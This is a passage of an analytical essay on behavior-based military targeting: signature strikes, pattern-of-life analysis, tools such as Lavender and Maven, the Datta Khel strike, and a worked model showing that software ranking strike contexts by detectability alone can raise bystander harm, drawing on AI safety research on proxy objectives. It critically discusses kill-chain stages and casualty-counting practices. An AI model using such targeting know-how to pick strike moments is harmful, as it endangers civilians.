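# Behavior-Based Targeting: How Optimizing for Detectability Can Harm Bystanders, and What Constrains It

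## How behavior becomes a targeting decision

Behavior-based targeting means choosing people to attack based on records of what they do, such as where they go, whom they call, and how and with whom they travel. Drones supply hours of video of roads and houses, phone networks supply locations and contacts, and software does a growing share of the sorting. An armed force uses the results to decide who someone is or where they will be, then acts on that decision, often with an air strike. People near the target also bear the consequences.

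Behavior-based targeting starts with a pattern of life, a record of the routine movements and contacts of a person or place. Analysts use it to infer identity, intent or future location. The record might include when a man leaves home, the garage where he stops on Thursdays and the numbers he calls most.

### Strikes on names and strikes on behavior

The CIA sorted its drone strikes into two categories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011). A personality strike targets a named person on the agency's "kill list". A signature strike targets people whose names are unknown, chosen because their behavior matches a pattern linked to militants. Officials told the newspaper that before a signature strike, the CIA watched a group through drone video and other means until it concluded that the members were plotting or carrying out attacks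 on US troops or interests.

The "signature" is the pattern of behavior. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected examples that mostly anonymous officials had given reporters, including training camps and gatherings of militant groups. No official list is public. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012), a critical investigation that drew on more than 130 interviews, linked signature strikes to pattern-of-life analysis and noted that the US government had never published the characteristics it looked for.

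The New York Times first reported the practice in February 2008, in an article that a student newspaper, The Tech, ran in abridged form as *Shift in Pakistan Could Curtail Attacks on Terrorist Suspects* (2008). The article described a relaxation of the rules a few weeks earlier, though it did not use the term "signature strike". American operators no longer had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader, and could attack convoys with the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, "so long as the risk of civilian casualties is judged to be low". Common Dreams' *The Drone War Doctrine We Still Know Nothing About* and Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, trace the public record to this article. The rules loosened again that summer, and Zenko quotes a Bush administration official describing the result: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

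The two labels describe what the attacker knew beforehand and give little information about who died. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that signature strikes had many times killed senior militants whom the agency identified only afterward. It is also not unusual in war to attack enemies without knowing their names. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney quoted by Common Dreams, said that an attacker in a traditional conflict needs only reasonable grounds for treating the target as part of the enemy force, but that this is much harder to determine when the enemy is clandestine.

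### Five stages, one man

Tomas is an invented thirty-year-old who repairs phones in a town near a front line. The army on the other side is looking for members of an armed group. Several details of his case come from *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which follows a fictional man through a simplified strike using technologies that, according to Airwars, advanced militaries already use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Official doctrine divides the work into more steps. For dynamic targeting, the Department of Defense (2018) lists steps that include find, fix, track, target and engage.

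The system first collects phone signals, camera footage, drone video and social media posts, and compiles them into a file on each person the sensors happen to detect. Intelligence officers decide which places to watch. In the Airwars story, they have drawn an electronic boundary around a disused community center and track the phone of anyone who crosses it. Tomas crosses it to collect a broken handset, so the system now has a record of his pattern of life, although nobody has yet made a decision about him in particular.

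The next stage is classification. The army uses the person's file, together with what it knows about people it already regards as members of the group, to assign the person a label. If software does this, it may first produce a similarity score, which ranks people by how closely their data resemble those of known members. The army then sets a threshold and treats anyone who scores above it as a target. Airwars' fictional army scores residents from 1 to 10 and classes anyone at seven or higher as a member. Its invented suspect scores seven. About 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has made six calls to its members in two weeks, and cameras have placed him near one of its bases three times.

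A phone repairer with soldiers among his customers could look much the same, and Tomas also scores seven. Two people have made decisions that affect him. The analyst on duty has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating and, in Airwars' version, skips part of the evidence. Someone else set the threshold, perhaps months ago and without Tomas in mind. If that person had chosen eight, Tomas's case would have gone no further.

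Once Tomas has a label, the army needs to find him. Analysts use the same movement records again, this time to forecast where he will be. The forecast produces contexts, each a possible place and time for an action, such as a home at night or a vehicle on an open road. Contexts differ in detectability, the probability that the army can correctly locate him in that context. Intelligence staff choose among the contexts, or a tracking tool raises an alert when he reaches a place they have marked. A signature strike often skips this stage because the behavior that makes a group look suspicious also shows where the group is.

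The fourth stage is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian property. Specialists usually prepare it from the chosen context, the weapon and whatever the army knows about who lives or passes nearby. Human Rights Watch (2024) found figures on Gaza that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake and seemed to use to project civilian harm. They divided the territory into 620 blocks, with population numbers that matched a ten-year-old census. Tomas's sister and her two children moved in with him last week, and whether the forecast includes them depends on how old its figures are.

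In the last stage, a commander reviews a package with the target's identity, the context, the expected harm and the expected military gain, then approves, rejects or postpones the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* treats targeting as a command function that requires the commander's oversight and involvement. The commander's seniority and the time taken to decide vary greatly. Summarizing press reports from the Obama years, Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law described a Pentagon video conference in which more than 100 officials debated names for the target list. Some names came up five or six times before they were added. The president made the final decision on personality strikes. The investigators could not establish what process, if any, governed signature strikes. In the Airwars story, the unit command approves the strike quickly because the system has marked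 the case as urgent.

By the time Tomas's case reaches the commander, the word "member" has replaced a seven out of ten. A commander who sees only the final package can reject the strike because of the expected harm, but has little basis for questioning who Tomas is. If staff pick the place and time before anyone estimates the harm, the commander can use the estimate to reject a bad choice, but staff won't have used it to look for a better one.

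### Analysts, scores and object detectors

Press coverage often uses the term "AI targeting" for very different kinds of work. In the published accounts of signature strikes in Pakistan, people applied behavioral rules that might be vague. Officers watched video and judged whether what they saw matched their idea of how militants behave.

Other systems score people. Lavender, an Israeli tool, rates how likely residents of Gaza are to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* summarizes testimony from six intelligence officers, who said the army used Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets. Another system, Where's Daddy?, is used at the location stage. It tracks phones and, according to Human Rights Watch's account of media reports, alerts operators when a person already marked as a target enters a particular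 place, often the family home.

The Israeli military, or IDF, disputes much of this. In a written reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It called the tool "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with the function attributed to Where's Daddy?, but could not confirm any other technical details about it.

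The US Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) set up Project Maven, which began by building software to detect and classify objects in drone video. The initial scope was 38 classes of objects, according to the department's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the effort, hoped that one analyst would do two or three times as much work, and said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". A detector of this sort can report a truck and three adults, but it has no information about who the adults are. If a later report calls them fighters, it relies on an inference that the detector did not make.

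The kinds of work have since moved closer together. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven grew into a platform that combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text, tracks targets and runs pattern-of-life analysis. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). When one screen shows a detected truck, a behavioral inference and a recommended action side by side, the user may find it hard to tell what each is based on.

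### What a system counts

Optimization is the search for the option that does best by some measure, called the objective. A courier company that wants to give good service might count deliveries per hour, because good service is hard to measure. That count is a proxy objective, the measurable quantity a system optimizes in place of everything its users care about. If drivers speed past a school to improve their count, the danger to children is a side effect, a consequence of an action that is not part of its goal.

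The company can respond by setting a constraint, a limit on how drivers may pursue the objective. If it fits the vans with devices that make speeding impossible, it sets a hard constraint, a limit that no gain in the objective can override. If it fines drivers for speeding, it imposes only a penalty, and a driver with enough parcels to deliver may decide that speeding is worth the fine.

The people who run a targeting system want to weaken an armed group, stay within the law, spare civilians and avoid the public anger that follows when they fail. These goals are much harder to measure than how many people the system finds and how reliably it finds them, so those two measures are tempting proxies. The system then accounts for harm to bystanders only if somebody adds it as a penalty or constraint and supplies an estimate of it. Harm is unmodeled when the objective and constraints omit it or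 the estimate misses it.

The rule that the New York Times reported in 2008 fits this scheme. Its objective was to hit convoys that looked like those of fleeing leaders, and its constraint was a low risk to civilians. But the constraint applied only to the estimated risk, so it did not protect a family the observers had not noticed. The IDF's stated rule instead bars strikes whose expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the permitted harm rises with the value of the target. This is not a hard constraint in the sense used here, even if commanders apply it strictly.

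Rewarding a system for finding people can change how much harm it does to bystanders, even if the system is not designed to cause that harm and does not measure it. This can happen when the places where people are easiest to find are related to the places where other people are close by.

### The wrong person, and the right person among others

A strike on Tomas can go wrong in two ways. If he only repairs phones, it hits the wrong person, even if no one else is hurt. If he is a fighter, the army has identified him correctly, but the missile may also kill his sister's children. The laws of war allow some harm to bystanders, so the second strike may be lawful even though it fails to protect the children.

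Two early American strikes illustrate the difference. In February 2002, a drone strike near Zhawar Kili in Afghanistan killed three men. It was allegedly the CIA's first targeted killing by drone. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law cite reports that the agency may have taken one of the men for Osama bin Laden, partly because of his height. A Pentagon spokeswoman called the target appropriate but conceded that officials did not yet know who it was. Later reports suggested that the three were local civilians collecting scrap metal. If so, more care to protect people near the target would not have saved them, because the strike was aimed at them.

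In Yemen in November 2002, the CIA killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a suspected planner of the bombing of the warship USS Cole. According to Zenko, an analyst who had listened to recordings of al-Harithi for years recognized his voice on a call from his car. His group had left a compound in two cars, with the men in one and the women in the other, and the missile hit the men's car. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," an unnamed official said. The CIA would have been just as certain of its target with the women in his car, so the decision to fire also depended on who was with him. Five other men died with al-Harithi, including a US citizen whose presence the CIA had not known about. Zenko classifies the attack as a signature strike, presumably because of these unidentified passengers, though its intended target was a named man.

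The remedies also differ. Better voice recognition would not have protected any women in al-Harithi's car, and an emptier road would not have saved the three scrap collectors. An army could identify every target correctly and still kill more bystanders than before if it confirmed each man's identity by waiting until he was home with his family.

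## Why choosing the most detectable moment can increase harm

Suppose an army has correctly identified a fighter and must decide where and when to act. Its software holds a list of contexts. Each context has a detectability, p, which the software estimates from the man's pattern of life, and an expected number of bystanders harmed, h. The software ranks the contexts by p alone. It either has no data on h or gives those data no weight, so the harm is unmodeled and p is the proxy objective.

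### Four contexts for one man

The table below uses invented figures. It treats h as the same whether or not the man is there, since an attack on a house he has just left still hits everyone inside. An army that tries again after each failure needs 1/p attempts on average, so the last column divides h by p.

| Context | Detectability (p) | Expected bystanders harmed (h) | Bystanders harmed per successful action (h/p) |
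|---|---|---|---|
| Home at night | 0.90 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Workplace | 0.60 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Vehicle on an open road | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Isolated site | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Ranking by p puts the home first, because an attempt there has a 0.90 chance of success, compared with 0.50 for the vehicle. But the expected harm per attempt is also ten times higher at the home, at 5.0 bystanders instead of 0.5. The ratio is smaller per successful action, because the army needs an average of two attempts on the vehicle for each success and only 1.1 at the home. The expected harm per success is still 5.6 bystanders at the home, compared with 1.0 for the vehicle.

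That comparison favors the vehicle too much if the army gets only one chance, since a failed attempt may warn the man, or he may carry out an attack the next day. With a single attempt, choosing the home over the vehicle raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points and harms 4.5 more bystanders, or 11.25 for each additional success. A commander who would accept that ratio has a reason to choose the home. One who would accept five harmed bystanders for a success should choose the vehicle, and one who would accept only one should choose the isolated site. The software ranks the home first regardless of which of these limits the commander holds.

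It would also do so no matter who lived there. When the sister of Tomas, the phone repairer, moved in with her two children, three more people were at risk in his home. A ranking by p would not change, because his own habits stayed the same.

### The vase in the robot's path

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents this kind of failure as a research problem called "negative side effects", and credits an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". In its example, a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers one part of a large environment can amount to indifference about the rest, so the robot may do serious damage for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

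The same is true of the example in the table. If the home's detectability were 0.61 instead of 0.90, it would be only one percentage point higher than the workplace's, but the software would still rank the home first, even though that choice would harm three more bystanders. Because h has no weight, no amount of harm can outweigh a gain in p.

Amodei and colleagues classed side effects among the problems that come from a wrong objective, which persist even if the system learns perfectly from unlimited data. Better sensors would therefore not solve this problem. If an army could forecast perfectly where the man will be, its ranking by p would be more accurate, but the home could still come first.

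Targeting differs from the vase example, where much of the difficulty is that the designer cannot list in advance everything the robot might break. Armies know about bystanders, so they make a collateral damage estimate. But harm does not affect the choice of context when staff make the estimate only after choosing, or when the estimate misses people.

Ranking contexts by detectability can increase harm even when a commander is free to refuse the first entry. The ranked list is only a recommendation, and in 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to cause harm. But suppose the commander allows at most three expected bystander casualties and goes down the list until an entry passes. The home fails, and the workplace passes with 2.0 expected casualties. The commander never reaches the next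 entry, the vehicle, which has only 0.5.

### How a longer list makes it worse

The average harm also rises with the number of contexts the army knows about. Suppose its analysts have found only some of the four in the table, with every combination equally likely, and the software picks the most detectable of those. The average harm is 1.9 bystanders if they have found one context, 3.25 with two, 4.25 with three and 5.0 with all four. Average detectability rises over the same steps from 0.58 to 0.73, 0.83 and 0.90, so each added context is an improvement by the measure the software uses.

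The pattern holds for lists of any length. Suppose p and h vary from context to context with a correlation r, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely they rise and fall together. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average harm changes along a straight line as detectability changes. The harm in any context then has three parts:

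h = (average h) + r × (standard deviation of h) × z + e

Here z is the context's detectability in standardized form, meaning the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average. The last term, e, is the part of the harm that has nothing to do with detectability, and it averages zero. The software picks the context with the largest z. Since e plays no part in that choice, it still averages zero among the contexts the software picks. The expected harm of the choice is therefore:

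(average h) + r × (standard deviation of h) × m

where m is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and n is the number of contexts on the list. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses this result to speed up database searches and credits it to David and Galambos. A "concomitant" is the value that comes along with the one selected, as h comes along with p.

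A University of Washington table gives m as 1.54 for ten contexts, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives it as 2.51 for a hundred. The next table applies the formula to an invented case in which a context puts four bystanders at risk on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Contexts on the list (n) | Expected maximum (m) | Expected harm if r = 0.5 | Expected harm if r = −0.5 |
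|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.42 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.88 | 2.12 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 6.06 | 1.94 |

When r is 0.5, choosing the most detectable of ten contexts raises expected harm by 29 percent, and choosing from a hundred raises it by 47 percent. The first additional context adds 0.42 bystanders, while the hundred contexts added between the last two rows contribute only 0.18 in total. Pham notes that for very long lists, m grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n, which is slow but unbounded.

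An army lengthens its list of contexts whenever it adds sensors, records for more weeks or divides the day into shorter slots. But the formula assumes that the contexts are independent, and some of the added ones are not. The same house at 9 p.m. and at 9:15 p.m. is nearly the same context, so a list of a thousand entries may have the same effect as a list of twenty independent ones.

The formula also describes an average. When r is 0.5, detectability accounts for only a quarter of the variation in harm, and many individual choices will put few people at risk. The increase would show up over a long series of strikes, and an investigator examining a single strike could easily miss it.

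Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more drastic result for much more capable systems. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes causes a catastrophe. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. The four-context table shows a milder version of this effect. Software that picked a context at random would put 1.9 bystanders at risk on average, against 5.0 for software that picks the most detectable one. The additional harm comes from the software being better at finding the man, although random choice still puts bystanders at risk.

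### How far the bell curve can be trusted

Neither p nor h can be exactly normal, since p lies between 0 and 1 and h is never negative. This hardly matters for p, because the software would make the same choice if it ranked contexts by the odds of finding the man or by any other quantity that rises with p, and only one such quantity needs to be normal. It matters more for h, but it affects the size of the increase in harm more than its direction. As long as average harm rises with detectability over the whole range, a longer list of independent contexts means more expected harm, whatever the shape of the distributions.

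The relationship could also change at the top of the range, where the software makes its choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a proxy's correlation with its target in one set of data may not hold once a system selects on the proxy, because selection can favor measurement errors or reach cases where the correlation breaks down. It also says that stronger optimization does not always make results worse.

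*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes research on when optimizing a proxy stops serving the true goal. This depends heavily on the tails of the discrepancy between the two, meaning how often extreme values occur. In the cases studied, optimizing the proxy stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy. A normal distribution has thin tails, but the distribution of crowd sizes at gatherings probably does not. If the contexts where a man is easiest to find include a family wedding or a funeral whose time and place everyone knows, the formula could greatly understate the harm.

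### Why people may be easiest to find in company

Choosing the most detectable context systematically increases harm only if r is positive. If r is zero, that context is no more dangerous to bystanders than any other. If r is negative, choosing it protects them, and a longer list protects them more, as in the last column of the second table. In the four-context table, r is 0.97 because the figures were chosen to illustrate the problem.

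There are reasons to expect a positive r in real life, though they come from reasoning about how people live and not from measurement. One is that an army needs a man to have a routine to forecast where he will be, and people do much of their routine with others, such as sleeping at home, working shifts and attending prayers. Those others keep the same hours, so they are often present when he is most predictable.

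Fixed addresses have a similar effect. The army can gather evidence about a house for weeks, while the army has to find a car again every time. But most fixed addresses are buildings where people live and work. A family is most likely to be home together at night, when the targeted man is most likely to be there too. His relatives' calls and visits may also help confirm where he lives.

The most detectable moment can also be one that puts fewer bystanders at risk. A man is much easier to follow on video in a lone car on an empty road than through a crowded market. Someone who expects an attack may sleep in a different place every night and leave his phone with his family, which makes his home a poor place to look for him. Someone who lives alone may be easy to find at home with nobody else at risk. The CIA identified al-Harithi on the road, apart from the women in his group.

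The sign of r may therefore depend on the sensor. Address records and phone histories tend to make a person easier to detect at home, while video makes him easier to detect on open ground. The sign may also differ from person to person, and what matters is the correlation across the contexts on a particular man's list. Published data on strikes on homes and vehicles help somewhat, but an army that always chose the most detectable context would mostly have records of homes. To estimate r, it would also need to know how many people were present in the contexts it passed over.

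### When attributes compete for resources

A theorem about incomplete objectives reaches a conclusion that sounds similar, but through a different mechanism. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the state of the world by L attributes. Utility, their measure of how good a state is overall, rises with every attribute. So does resource use, and because resources are limited, the attributes can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a lower bound. A robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one, and it keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

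Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lower bound. If one of them were still above it, the robot could reduce that attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process had not settled.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy in this way does harm. In one example, utility is the sum of two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), which cannot fall below zero and are subject to the resource limit 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. A robot that maximizes only happiness ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a drop from 6 if both attributes started at 3, but a slight rise from 4 if both started at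 2, even though beauty is gone.

Unmentioned attributes can thus reach their minimum without leaving people worse off. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives two conditions under which the loss is certain and can be arbitrarily large. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the states that respect the resource limit and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some unmentioned attribute has a lower bound low enough for its fall to cause the loss. Conversely, if compactness fails, the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

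Neth considers compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not by itself imply any loss. The happiness example satisfies it, but utility fell there only from some starting states. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The results also concern only the long run and don't show how quickly the loss occurs.

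Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds and optimization runs to its end, people finish worse off than they began.

### What carries over to targeting

If we treat bystander safety and detectability as separate attributes, several of the theorem's conditions hold. The proxy leaves out safety, and the people who run the system want more of both attributes, other things being equal. Software that chooses from a short list also maximizes its proxy immediately rather than over a long run.

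The theorem's proof depends on the robot always being able to give up a little of one attribute to gain a little more of another. That condition fails when an army chooses from a list of contexts, because the army cannot improve its chance of finding a man at home by putting more people in the house.

If the list gained a fifth context, a market at noon where p is 0.40 and h is 20, software that minimized safety would pick it. Software that selects by detectability would not, because the home has a higher p. The harm from selecting by detectability depends on how many people happen to be present in the most detectable context, which might be five or none.

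It is also uncertain whether safety could fall far enough to satisfy the second theorem. The number of people within reach of the weapon limits the harm, and the guarantee applies only if the maximum harm would bring utility below whatever level one has in mind.

Including bystanders in the objective does not necessarily change the choice. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) build on the same model but study proxies that include every attribute and weigh them differently than people do. Optimizing such a proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. But people may value some points on the frontier very little, and optimizing some proxy of this kind leads to any such point.

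All four original contexts are on the frontier. The market is not, because the vehicle is both more detectable and safer for bystanders. Any score that rises with p and falls with h would therefore rank the market below the vehicle, but it could still rank the home first. For example, if the software deducted 0.05 from p for each expected bystander harmed, the home would score 0.65 and the vehicle 0.475. Cross and colleagues show that bad proxies of this kind exist, but do not estimate how often designers or training would produce one.

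Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem more closely matches how an intelligence unit divides its time. An analyst who spends an hour finding a man cannot spend that hour counting who else lives in his house. If commanders judge the unit by how many people it locates and how surely, it improves its results with every hour it moves from counting to finding, until it does only the minimum counting the rules allow. Actual Balance is plausible here because an army that hardly checks for bystanders may well be worse off, by its own standards, than one that checks more and finds fewer people.

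This effect and the selection effect can occur together. The software puts the home at the top of the list, and the staff have too little time to notice that a sister and two children have moved in.

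## Errors in deciding who is a target

Choosing the context carefully does not protect a phone repairer whom the army has mistaken for a fighter. That mistake can come from officers watching video or from software that scores a whole population.

### Behavior that fighters and their neighbors share

*Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012) reported that President Obama had approved signature strikes in Pakistan on training camps and on suspicious compounds in areas that militants controlled. Some State Department officials complained to the White House that the CIA's criteria were too lax. One senior official repeated a joke that when the agency sees "three guys doing jumping jacks", it thinks it has found a terrorist training camp. Skeptics pointed out that men loading fertilizer onto a truck might be bombmakers or farmers.

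When explaining the method to Obama, CIA deputy director Steve Kappes said the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity, "but we don't always know who they are", according to a Newsweek account reprinted in Truthdig's *The President’s Kill List*. Later written rules included at least one narrower criterion. Guidance on targets other than high-value terrorists gives vehicles carrying improvised bombs as an example, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016). This criterion is less likely to fit bystanders such as farmers, but an analyst still has to recognize the vehicle from the air.

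The more other people share a behavior, the less reliably it identifies a target. Suppose an area has 100 large gatherings of men in a month. Militants hold ten of them, and the other 90 are weddings, funerals and council meetings. Armed men and parked trucks appear at nine of the militant gatherings and 18 of the others. An analyst who flags every gathering with this signature flags 27, of which only nine are militant. The signature catches 90 percent of the militant gatherings and wrongly flags only 20 percent of the others, but its precision, the share of flagged cases that belong to the group sought, is one in three.

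Precision is low because the base rate, the share of examined cases that belong to the group sought, is only 10 percent. If militants held half of the gatherings, the same signature would flag 45 of theirs and 10 others, and its precision would be 82 percent.

US counterterrorism officials defended their approach by telling Becker and Shane that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top al-Qaeda operative, "are probably up to no good". This is in effect a claim about the base rate. One official added that al-Qaeda is too insular and paranoid for innocent neighbors to hitch rides in its trucks. That argument is reasonable for a truck full of bombs but weaker for a town under militant influence, where people still trade, marry and settle disputes.

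Analysts can also misjudge who is inside a correctly identified site. In January 2015, a US strike killed Warren Weinstein, an American development expert, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker, whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. Childress and Boghani (2015) reported in *Why the U.S. Doesn’t Always Know Who It’s Killing in Drone Strikes* that the administration confirmed it was a signature strike. Obama said the CIA believed the compound belonged to al-Qaeda but did not know exactly who was inside. He also said the operation had complied with the guidelines.

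### The meeting at Datta Khel

On March 17, 2011, some 40 men met at a bus depot in Datta Khel, a town in North Waziristan, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. The meeting was a jirga, the council that handles most such disputes in Pakistan's tribal areas. The law schools at Stanford and NYU, which gathered testimony from nine witnesses, survivors and relatives, described those present as government-appointed tribal leaders, officials and members of a locally recruited police force. Four men from a local Taliban group reportedly came too, because no settlement would hold without them. A Pakistani commander, Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, said the elders had told the military about the meeting ten days in advance. At about 10:45 a.m., a US drone fired several missiles at the two circles where the men sat.

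US officials said that all the dead were militants. "These people weren't gathering for a bake sale," one told the New York Times, as quoted in the monitoring group Airwars' file on the strike. Accounts of the toll differ widely. On the day of the strike, Associated Press (2011) reported that Pakistani intelligence officials said everyone killed was a militant, while Pakistan's army chief said the missiles had hit "peaceful citizens". Eleven months later, *New light on Pakistani drone war's death toll* (Associated Press, 2012) reported the results of a field investigation.

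| Account | Reported by | People killed | Militants among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani intelligence officials, same day | Associated Press (2011) | 38 | 38 |
| Taliban sources, soon afterward | Airwars | 26 | 12 |
| Internal Pakistani record | Airwars | 41 | None identified |
| Villagers and Pakistani officials, 2012 | Associated Press | 42 | 4 |
| US officials, 2012 | Associated Press | About half the villagers' figure | All |

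The villagers' account has the most public evidence. A farmer counted 42 caskets at the funeral and gave the reporter the victims' names, and Airwars lists 33 victims named by various sources. US officials based their lower total on the number of people visible in their surveillance footage from before and during the attack, but have not released it.

The villagers were also willing to say that the dead were militants. The Associated Press reporter spoke to about 80 people at the sites of ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous 18 months, and they said that at least 138 of the 194 dead were militants. Without Datta Khel, the figure is 134 of 152, or 88 percent. Some of the civilians killed in the other strikes were women and children in rooms near the fighters, so targets were identified more accurately than the 88 percent figure suggests. US officials disputed several of these tolls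 and said they had no reliable evidence of any civilian deaths.

The people killed at Datta Khel were in the group that the missiles were aimed at. US officials said that the group was heavily armed, that some members had links to al-Qaeda and that all of them "acted in a manner consistent with" militants who had such links. The officials claimed a known connection for some of the men and inferred one for the others from their behavior. But the police at the meeting carried arms as part of their job, and the Taliban delegates were there to approve the settlement. An ordinary jirga could therefore have matched much of the officials' description.

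A mistaken signature may not fully explain the strike. The day before, Pakistan had released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two men in Lahore. Airwars cites a US official who reportedly called the strike retaliation for Davis's imprisonment. It also cites a report that the US ambassador tried to stop the strike but the CIA's director overruled him. If anger influenced the decision, better targeting criteria might not have prevented the strike.

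### How counting rules can hide mistakes

Becker and Shane reported that the administration had adopted a disputed method of counting the dead. Several officials said the method in effect treated "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Zenko notes that US military doctrine doesn't define "military-age male". In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, soldiers could require biometric scans of "fighting-age" men, meaning those aged 15 to 70.

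The government denied that it counted this way. In 2013, a White House summary of its strike policy stated that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that officials did not deem all such men near a target to be combatants. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) repeated the denial in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). Taken literally, these statements deny only that all such men were counted as combatants, and the newspaper had already reported one exception. ODNI also said that its non-combatant figures included people whom analysts had too little evidence to call combatants, which is the opposite of the reported default. Agencies may have changed their method between 2012 and 2016 or used different methods at the same time, but no public record settles this.

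The reported method counts dead men as combatants unless intelligence later clears them, so it can hide a large drop in precision. Suppose that strikes kill 100 men, 30 of whom had nothing to do with the armed group, and that intelligence later clears one in ten of those 30. The agency would record 97 combatants and three mistakes, although its real precision was 70 percent. If it loosened its criteria until 50 of the 100 dead men had nothing to do with the group, and intelligence cleared five of them, it would record 95 combatants. Its real precision would have fallen by 20 points, but its recorded precision would have fallen by only two.

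People who relied on those records could not tell good targeting criteria from bad ones. If analysts used the dead as confirmed examples of militants, they would carry the mistakes into the next set of criteria, though no source shows that US agencies did this. The method would still record the deaths of women and young children, so it would mainly hide the misidentification of men.

It is difficult to show that someone killed in a strike was wrongly identified as a target. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law found little evidence that US authorities visited strike sites, and noted that missiles often left bodies unrecognizable. Officials told the New York Times that the CIA and NSA watched the aftermath on video, tracked funerals and intercepted calls about who had died. Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane that they didn't believe the resulting civilian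 tolls, which one administration official had put in the "single digits" for Pakistan under Obama. Another official, troubled by the counting, said of the analysts, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

A similar practice may have existed in Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* drew on leaked documents that classed some 200 of the people killed in a US campaign in the country's northeast as "enemy killed in action". Their source said that labeling the dead as enemies until proven otherwise was commonplace. In The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015), Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union contrasted this with the Red Cross's teaching that a person is presumed civilian when there is doubt. US Special Operations Command declined to comment on The Intercept's reporting about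 Afghanistan.

ODNI reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from January 2009 to the end of 2015 killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Non-governmental estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. ODNI argued that the government had video, intercepts and informants that outside groups lacked, that those groups might count secretly identified fighters as civilians, and that terrorist organizations spread false reports.

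Even if all of that is true, Datta Khel is hard to fit into the official total. If the villagers were right about the 38 civilians and tribal police, that strike alone would account for 33 to 59 percent of the non-combatant deaths ODNI acknowledged over seven years. ODNI did not discuss individual strikes, so outsiders cannot tell how it counted the people killed at Datta Khel.

### How Lavender reportedly scored people

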